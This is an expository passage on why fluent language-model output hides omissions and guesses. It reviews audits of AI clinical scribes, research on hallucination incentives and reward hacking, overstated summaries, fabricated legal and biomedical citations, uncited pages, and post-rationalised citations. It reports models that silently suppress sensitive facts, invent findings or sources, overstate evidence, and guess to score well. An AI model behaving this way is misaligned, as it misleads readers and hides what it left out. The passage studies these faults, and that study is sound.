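Developers also leave things out on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. Axon, for example, keeps the severity of the charge out of the drafting of police reports. Other developers train or instruct a model to avoid certain topics, and the reader may not know this.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits DeepSeek, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers compared each prompt with the reasoning and with the final answer. They found that answers on sensitive topics omitted factual content and material related to transparency, and that reading the reasoning could help recover suppressed information.

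When an answer lacks a fact, the model may never have produced it, or may have produced it and then left it out. Comparing the answer with the model's reasoning can show which, much as a transcript does for a clinical note. A single omission would prove little, because any short answer leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. Brevity is a less likely explanation if the omitted facts tend to be politically sensitive. Even then, the comparison alone cannot show whether the pattern comes from training, instructions or a later filter.

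A declared gap does less harm than a hidden one, because a reader who receives a refusal knows to look elsewhere. A fluent answer that leaves out the sensitive part gives the reader no sign that anything is missing.

### Audits of clinical notes

Most audits of medical scribes find more omissions than any other kind of error. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real consultations into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part to two commercial scribes while a researcher read the patient's. Two residents read each script to each product, producing 44 draft notes. The residents then checked the notes for errors, counting an omission when a note lacked "key information". They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors (83 per cent) and 33 of the other's 61 (54 per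 cent).

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to four commercial scribes and a free one. They graded the notes against lists of key elements that two clinical experts had drawn up for each case. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3 per cent of the elements, and 76.3 per cent of the errors were omissions.

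The recordings and lists came from an older experiment by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. They gave GPT-4 each transcript three times with a one-line request for a clinical note. The request did not include who would read the note or what they would need. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86.3 per cent of the errors were omissions. In the emergency-department study, reviewers found that GPT-4 omitted relevant information from 47 per cent of its summaries and GPT-3.5 from 50 per cent. These two experiments are now of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

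Only one of these audits took place in live practice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot from the summer of 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. For each rated note, the physician said whether the draft left out anything they would have included without the AI. Physicians reported omissions in 64 of the 356 drafts (18 per cent).

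The largest set of annotations comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups. Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45 per cent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent. Fox and colleagues, who describe the work as vendor-affiliated, explain that the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences and the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

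| Audit | Omission figure | Share of what | Who decided what belonged in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% | Each product's errors | Residents reviewing the drafts |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | All errors | Experts, in a list for each case |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | All errors | Experts, in a list for each case |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% | Notes rated | The physician who saw the patient |
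| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | Transcript sentences | Doctors annotating the text |

### Why the figures cannot be compared

The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors a product makes, so a scribe could lower it just by inventing more. In Anderson and colleagues' study, omissions were about three-quarters of the errors, but the average note omitted only about 20 per cent of the key elements. The second figure is much closer to a measure of coverage. It ranged from 13.3 per cent for the best platform to 34.1 per cent for the free one, which also wrote the shortest notes.

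The figures from Asgari and colleagues look small because a transcript contains so many sentences. If a consultation had 200 sentences and the note had 20, their rates would give about seven omissions and 0.3 hallucinations. Omissions would then make up about 96 per cent of the errors, a larger share than in any other audit in the table.

The audits also differ in how they decided what should have been in the note. If an audit uses a list drawn up in advance, every listed fact missing from the note counts as an omission, including facts that a busy doctor might reasonably leave out. Taylor and colleagues' physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could not report the omission of a fact they had forgotten. The choice of reviewer also affects the count. When Fox and colleagues applied different reviewing models and instructions to the same candidate errors,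 the omission share ranged from 22.3 to 33.9 per cent. In their full census it was 23.1 per cent.

The type of document may also matter. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, only 10 of the 46 errors were omissions. That scribe had video as well as sound, and it recorded medication histories, which have the same few entries for every drug. Software that has to fill in a dose may be more likely to enter the wrong one than to leave it blank.

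When two audits use the same denominator, their results can be much closer. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4 per cent of notes, close to the 18 per cent in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. Their methods differ so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

None of the percentages in the table is a rate of material omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records deleted words or omissions for all six products it covers, yet rates every product's notes good or excellent. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, had doctors rate the severity of each error so that trivial gaps would count for less. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians rated 7 of the 64 omissions as a serious risk if uncorrected, including a CT scan that the clinician had discussed but the note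 left out. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 9 of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions, and two of the five platforms left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin.

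## Why fluent text hides gaps and guesses

The original note about the rash contained two unsupported sentences. The repaired note contained no false sentences but could still mislead a doctor. Both read equally smoothly, so a reader could not have detected either problem from the prose alone. This is partly because of how developers train models and tell them what to write, and partly because of how people judge what they read.

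### Grading that rewards guesses

A student who is unsure of an answer usually guesses, because a blank earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models produce confident falsehoods for much the same reason. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that any such model can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model is bad at telling valid statements from errors, it must also produce errors:

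err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is how often it misjudges statements drawn from an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and is usually small after pretraining.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

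Post-training, the later stage that turns this model into a useful assistant, could teach it to answer "I don't know". But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is always better than zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score for a guess becomes

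p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 60 per cent sure does better to say that it doesn't know.

The same reasoning should apply to a clinical note if the grader rewards completeness and never checks the note against the transcript. An invented examination would then score better than an empty heading. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than a blank when the documents lack the answer.

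This argument concerns which behaviour scores best, and it doesn't show that real models guess because of their scores. Vempala, one of the four researchers, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Naboulsi (2026) came closer to testing the link in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models at successive stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. He reasoned that if rewards for well-sourced answers were the cause, the rate should rise most on questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. It didn't, and he concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven. The models may instead have become better at following instructions, including instructions to supply citations.

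Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a language model must always produce another token and cannot detect when it lacks grounds for one, so better grading can change only the style of its errors. They propose using their own external checker, which blocks answers it cannot verify. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and they accept that a model can learn when to produce it as a pattern. Models also seem to have a basis for learning that pattern, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Better grading could therefore reduce guessing, though Kalai and colleagues' argument does not imply that it would end it.

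### Templates with empty headings

Clinical templates usually have a heading for the examination, even when nobody examined the patient. That heading can lead a language model to write a finding, just as the words "Examination shows" can. However, the evidence that templates cause models to invent findings is indirect.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines an autobiography that a model generated day by day in 2025. In a test of whether newer models would do better, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 received the original prompt and template, which included sample days, and one quotation for each of 60 days. Every entry from both models failed verification against the documented record of the person's life. This is an extreme case because the models had almost nothing to work from. Both also used the template, so the test cannot separate the template's effect from that of the missing material.

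Naboulsi's experiment is a cleaner comparison because it kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result. A heading also prompts the model for a particular kind of content and seems likely to have a similar effect, though the experiment did not include clinical notes.

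Templates can also reduce guessing. For example, the INSERT markers in Axon's police-report drafts let the model complete the form without making anything up. Formats can cause omissions too, and apparently did when the scribe left out diagnoses the clinician had stated aloud.

### Lost hedges, dates and scope

A summary has to leave words out, and the words that limit a finding are easy to lose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it changed in any of three ways:

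- a finding about particular participants became a statement about a whole category;
- a result in the past tense moved into the present;
- a description became a recommendation.

In one trial, two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the doses, the placebo comparison and the length of the trial, and a doctor could easily mistake it for settled advice.

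Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When simply asked to summarise the abstracts, ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 summaries, Llama 3.3 in 89, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40 and the older Claude 2 in 19. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent.

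These counts include some harmless changes. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense counts as an overgeneralisation, although many readers would hardly notice it. All ten models are also out of date.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven more recent systems on research reports. For each conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (badly misleading). A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

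On every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. The range was 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Some reports combined findings that nobody had tested together. One claimed that three techniques for making models more efficient would jointly keep a very large model fast, although the sources had evaluated them only separately.

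Two people scored 73 of the conclusions themselves, and one agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The true rates could therefore be much lower, but the fault would still be common even after a large correction.

Part of the cause may be that the systems open few of the documents they cite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, and they relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. Either change alone had a smaller effect. Despite the earlier result, instructions can evidently help, at least when they are specific and the model has the text it needs to follow them.

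A model can also add doubt where a plain statement would be right. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, which he kept out of the search results. When he asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied. It made that clear in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers to the same questions. Most of the other answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it.

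In Zyskind's tests, the models' answers claimed 43 times that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. They could usually recognise these exaggerations when asked to check, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them.

### Material from training

Zyskind's experiment also shows how hard it is to keep a model's training from influencing what it writes. He gave six models the same open question twice, each time with four papers. The second time, he replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic. The share of answers that hedged about whether the question was open fell from 61 to 33 per cent.

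Removing a paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model hadn't learned about it in training, but by only 14 when it had. Some answers named the missing paper, and 81 per cent of those hedged, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. A document removed from the source record can apparently still influence the text, although familiar papers may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, so memory may not account for the whole gap.

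A careful user can notice when an answer names a paper that nobody supplied, but can rarely tell when it adds an ordinary medical phrase that nobody supplied.

### How people judge an account

Most readers of a generated narrative have only the text to go on, so how they judge it matters as much as how the model wrote it. The most relevant research began with juries. Jurors hear evidence piecemeal, from witnesses who each know part of what happened. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, proposed that jurors first turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits the story best. The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) lists the four standards by which jurors are supposed to judge such a story:

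- coverage, or how much of the evidence it accounts for;
- coherence, or whether it is consistent, plausible and complete;
- uniqueness, or whether it is the only plausible story;
- goodness of fit with a verdict.

Jurors have heard the evidence, so they can at least try to apply all four criteria. The doctor who reads the note about the rash cannot assess coverage without the transcript. Uniqueness is just as hard to assess, because the rival explanation depends on the amoxicillin, which the note omits. The doctor can judge coherence from the text alone, and the note is very coherent.

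In later experiments, the two researchers varied how easily people could construct a story from the evidence. This changed people's verdicts, although they remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. People who judged the case once, at the end, behaved as the story model predicts, while those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adding up separate items. Reading a note straight through is closer to judging once at the end, which may be why unsupported details are easier to accept in a note than in a list.

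The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that extra detail can make an account seem more probable when it must make it less so. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. Then they asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of respondents chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

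P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

One objection is that people take "bank teller" in this context to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version that ruled out that reading, and more than half of the respondents still made the error.

The more claims a note makes, the more likely it is that at least one is unsupported. If a note makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Yet adding an examination and a cause to the note about the rash makes it look like the work of a thorough clinician.

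Ease of reading may have a similar effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants on people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Easier wording can also make a statement seem truer, but repetition has the strongest and most reliable effect. This research is therefore better evidence about an error that staff copy from one note to the next than about polished prose in general.

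None of these experiments used generated reports. *Generics in science communication* (2026) comes a little closer. It compared how laypeople, scientists and two language models interpret sentences such as "parental warmth is protective", which don't specify how many people they apply to. Their interpretations differed, and the study warns that scientists who use such sentences may lead the public to overgeneralise. Language models' summaries are full of such sentences. Zyskind tested how model-written answers affect readers, but his readers were other models, and people might react differently. When the answer did not clearly describe a question as open, the models advised researchers to explain what was new about a project in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent when it did.

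### When coherence stops being evidence

Together, these findings suggest the following argument:

1. A language model produces coherent text whether or not the source record supports it.
2. Readers who cannot see the record take coherence as a sign of support.
3. A sign is useful only if it appears more often when the thing it indicates is present than when it is absent.
4. So coherence tells readers of generated text little about support, and those who rely on it will trust unsupported claims too much.

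Probability theory makes the third premise precise. Let S mean that the record supports a claim and C that the claim reads coherently. The odds of support after reading are

P(S | C) / P(not S | C) = [P(C | S) / P(C | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

Suppose a human writer expresses 90 per cent of supported claims coherently, but only 45 per cent of unsupported ones, perhaps because people often become vague when they are unsure. Coherence then doubles the odds that a claim is supported. If a model expresses 99 per cent of both kinds coherently, coherence doesn't change the odds. These figures are invented, and nobody would expect a real model to match them exactly. For example, a model's unsupported claim sometimes contradicts another line in the same note, and a careful reader can catch it.

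The invented examinations in clinical notes, the failed memoir entries and the overstated research reports support the first premise well. The second is less certain. Jurors and students seem to rely on coherence, but a doctor who has found several mistakes in a scribe's notes may have learned not to. The argument applies most clearly to people who receive generated text without knowing how often it goes wrong.

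### Whether human writers do the same

People smooth their accounts too. Of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 54 per cent already contained a broad conclusion before any model processed them. Scientists also seem to write more boldly in some parts of a paper than in others. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it was given the abstract than when it was given the discussion. A model that is given only abstracts may just be repeating the authors' confidence.

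If people wrote unsupported claims as coherently as models do, coherence would be a poor sign of support in both kinds of text. Language models then wouldn't have made the sign less useful, but generated text would be no safer to trust. Researchers need to compare people and models on the same material to find out whether they differ.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the models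 were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Singha Roy and colleagues tested much newer systems but did not score any reports by people.

A fair comparison is also becoming harder, because many people now write with a model's help. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8 per cent after language models came into wide use, while assertive language stayed about the same. This drop would be expected if models were removing authors' caution, but academic writing style could have changed for other reasons.

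The vendor study cited in the scribe audit also found more hallucinations in AI clinical notes than in physicians' own, though the gap was smaller. That comparison doesn't account for the physician having been in the consultation, so a colleague who doubts an unsupported line can ask the physician what happened.

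## Citations: real, supporting and actually used

A citation in text written by a language model can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may exist but not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the model never relied on it. A reader can search for the source to check that it exists and read it carefully to judge whether it supports the claim, but cannot tell from the finished text whether the model relied on it.

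### References to sources that do not exist

The best-known count of invented references is *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a generative model made up. Charlotin, who also offers an automated reference checker, had listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the list had 2,184 cases by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

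In an early case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's list cannot show how often models invent cases, because it leaves out every fake that no court noticed and has no total number of filings to compare with. The trend is also hard to read. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites the list's figure of 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Yet Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both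 can be right if the first quarter was the peak. But the list depends partly on people sending cases in, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) points out, so recent quarters may look low until late entries arrive.

Medical research offers a better count because the total number of references checked is known. *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, describes an automated check of 2,471,758 papers published since January 2023. The program checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as likely fake, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. But the share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according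 to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The audit could not determine who or what invented the references. Topaz and colleagues mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which produce papers for sale, as possible sources. The true number of fakes is probably higher than 4,046. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the main biomedical index gives each paper. An invented paper seems less likely to have one. The researchers also checked how many flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes the program had missed.

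Topaz went looking for fake references after an AI app he was using to polish his own paper inserted one. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that the fakes in his audit appeared in nearly 3,000 papers, and that nobody had yet corrected or retracted any of those papers.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

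A reference can also point to a real source but get some of its details wrong. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines a report on customer service and AI that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. Only 5 of the report's 45 references correctly identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or some other false detail, and 12 were too vague to match to any source. GPTZero sells the tool that flagged the report, so it gains from finding bad references. But the *Financial Times* confirmed the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and the organisations named in the disputed case studies rejected the claims about them.

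GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify supported the passage that cited it. Put together, its two sets of verdicts show how little the accuracy of a reference says about support:

| The reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

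One reference in KPMG's report gives the wrong title and date for a Škoda press release, but the press release supports the claim. Another correctly names an article about the bank UBS, but the article does not describe the AI agents that the report attributes to the bank. A third cites a source about the telecoms company KPN in which the "agents" are people. A checker that only looked up titles would have rejected the Škoda reference and accepted the UBS one.

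Court filings have the same two kinds of fault. LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and, according to Legal Reader's summary, found that 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20 per cent were quotations that do not appear in the opinion. Giving a model real documents to cite should reduce the invented cases, but it does not ensure that the documents support the model's claims. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. That study first appeared in 2024, so newer tools may do better.

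### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two figures. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe precision as the average correctness of the citations and recall as the share of statements that have a correct one:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims in the text

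Suppose the model had added citations to the original note about the rash, and count each of its five sentences as one claim:

- S1, the three-day itchy rash, cites the patient's description, which supports it.
- S2, the examination, cites the clinician's remark about examining the patient. She said that she could not, so the citation fails.
- S3, the cause, cites the patient's guess about washing powder, which does not support a settled cause.
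- S4, no fever or breathlessness, cites the patient's answers, which support it.
- S5, the advice to call back, has no citation.

Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 2/4. Two of the five claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 2/5. The transcript does support S5, but a reader would have to find the passage on their own.

Either figure can mislead by itself. If the model deleted the citations on S2 and S3, precision would rise to 2/2, but the invented examination would stay in the note. If the patient had described the rash six more times and the model cited every description, precision would rise from 2/4 to 8/10, even though the added citations supported no new claim. Wallat and colleagues give a real example of such unnecessary citations. A model was asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. It attached three citations to the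 book's title, which was already in the question, and none to its answer of three months. Recall would reveal both problems, but not an omission such as the missing amoxicillin.

GPTZero's verdicts give the KPMG report a precision of 12/33, or 36 per cent, among the references GPTZero could identify. Counting partial support raises this to 19/33, or 58 per cent. Nobody can calculate recall from the same data, because GPTZero did not check every claim. GPTZero only suspects that an AI research tool produced the references. The nearest comparison for current research agents comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who found that every system often overstated its evidence. Their standard was stricter than that of most precision tests, because a source can support the core of a claim without justifying its strength.

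### Pages that nobody credits

A search assistant can also read and use a page without citing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 logged conversations with assistants that could search the web. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92 per cent of its answers. It wrote 34 per cent of its answers without explicitly fetching anything from the web, compared with 24 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

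Strauss and colleagues estimate that Gemini and Sonar each left about three relevant sites uncited per question on average. GPT-4o's gap looked tiny, but they attribute this to the limited information disclosed in its logs. They also estimate that, on identical questions, assistants gave between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations for each extra relevant page they visited. At those rates, five more pages would add about one citation for the lowest-rate assistant and two for the highest. They conclude that the gap results from companies' product design rather than technical necessity.

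The products in the study are more than a year old, and the logs record visits, which are only weak evidence of use because an assistant may open a page and find nothing it needs. Still, some of the uncited pages probably influenced the answers. Their publishers lose credit and readers, and the answers become harder to check. Someone who follows every citation won't find the source of a mistake that came from an uncited page, or learn that the assistant opened an uncited page that contradicted the answer.

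### Answers that come before their sources

A model may cite a source that it never used. Wallat and colleagues call one version of this post-rationalisation: the model answers from what it learned in training, then looks through the supplied documents for one that seems to match. By their definition, a citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved.
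2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Germany and has two documents. One says that the capital is Berlin, and the other says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model gets its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and cited that document only because it agreed, the citation would be unfaithful, but the reply would look the same. If it cited the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation would also fail to support the answer. Some systems write an answer first and search for sources afterwards. Their citations cannot meet the condition that the source was actually used, even when the sources support the answer.

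To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues gave a question and five Wikipedia passages to Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They then took a short statement from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. A couple of words without context are not a good reason to cite a passage, so if the model now cited that passage, it was probably matching words.

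In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

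The two experiments differ in ways that affect their results:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion, and three agents trained from it |
| Questions | One set, answered from Wikipedia | Three sets from Wikipedia and one from other web text |
| Planted text | A cited phrase, usually 2 to 4 tokens | Four words from a cited sentence |
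| Citations allowed | Several for one phrase | Exactly one per sentence |
| Cases counted | Those where the original statement reappeared | All cases, whether or not the planted words reappeared |
| Comparison without planted text | No | Yes |

Khan and Bhuyan added the comparison because a model might cite the altered passage anyway. They subtract one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | text planted) − P(cites the passage | no text planted)

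Counting only citations on the relevant sentence made a large difference in one version of the test, in which the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. Without the planted words, the model always cited that passage somewhere in its new answer, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. With them, it did so 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so that high rate isn't evidence of word-matching. Counting only citations on the relevant sentence gave an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

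The fairest comparison between the experiments uses the version that planted the words in a retrieved passage the model had not cited. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57 per cent of cases. Qwen2.5 did so in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on the three Wikipedia sets and 2.9 per cent on the other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the sets, but the 9.1 per cent set is closer to one in eleven.

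The missing comparison does not explain why 57 per cent is so much higher, because Khan and Bhuyan show that the rate without planted words must be close to zero in this version. Removing those words restores the original passages and therefore the original answer. The rule about the number of citations may explain part of the gap. Command R+ could keep its original citation and add the altered passage, whereas Qwen2.5 could not cite both. The models also differ, and Wallat and colleagues calculated their rates only from answers in which the statement came back. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

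Both experiments measure how often a model takes bait, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the summary by Wallat and colleagues describes their result as "up to 57% of the citations". Without bait, a model might cite the right passage more often. It might also ignore the bait and still cite a passage it never used, which neither experiment would detect.

A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. In the Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in the right article both times and attached the wrong number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that a model citing the altered passage is just following the instruction to use the passages, since the planted words really are there. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. The experiments do show that a few stray words can change which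 passage a model cites without changing its answer.

### Rewards for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training could fix the problem. Companies and researchers now train search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other teams had trained this way from Qwen2.5. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, took the bait about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often on all four sets of questions, but only the 3-percentage-point difference on the web text was statistically significant.

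This makes sense because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. The experiment could only reliably detect a change of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. It also gave every agent the same five passages and turned off searching, which the agents had trained to do. An agent that chose its own documents might cite them differently. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. That might teach a model to ignore stray phrases, but nobody has shown that it would teach the model to cite what it used.

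### How Llama decides to cite

Planting text shows only a model's outward behavior. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They asked it simple factual questions, each with a single document. In one run the document contained the answer, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it stated an unrelated fact. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

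They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. After each swap they measured whether the model had become more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. If *d* is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, the score for a swap is

score = (d after the swap − d with the unrelated document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the unrelated document)

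A score of 1 means that the swap fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single component determined whether the model cited. Corrupting one attention head removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. An important early step was matching the name in the document with the name in the question. Swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

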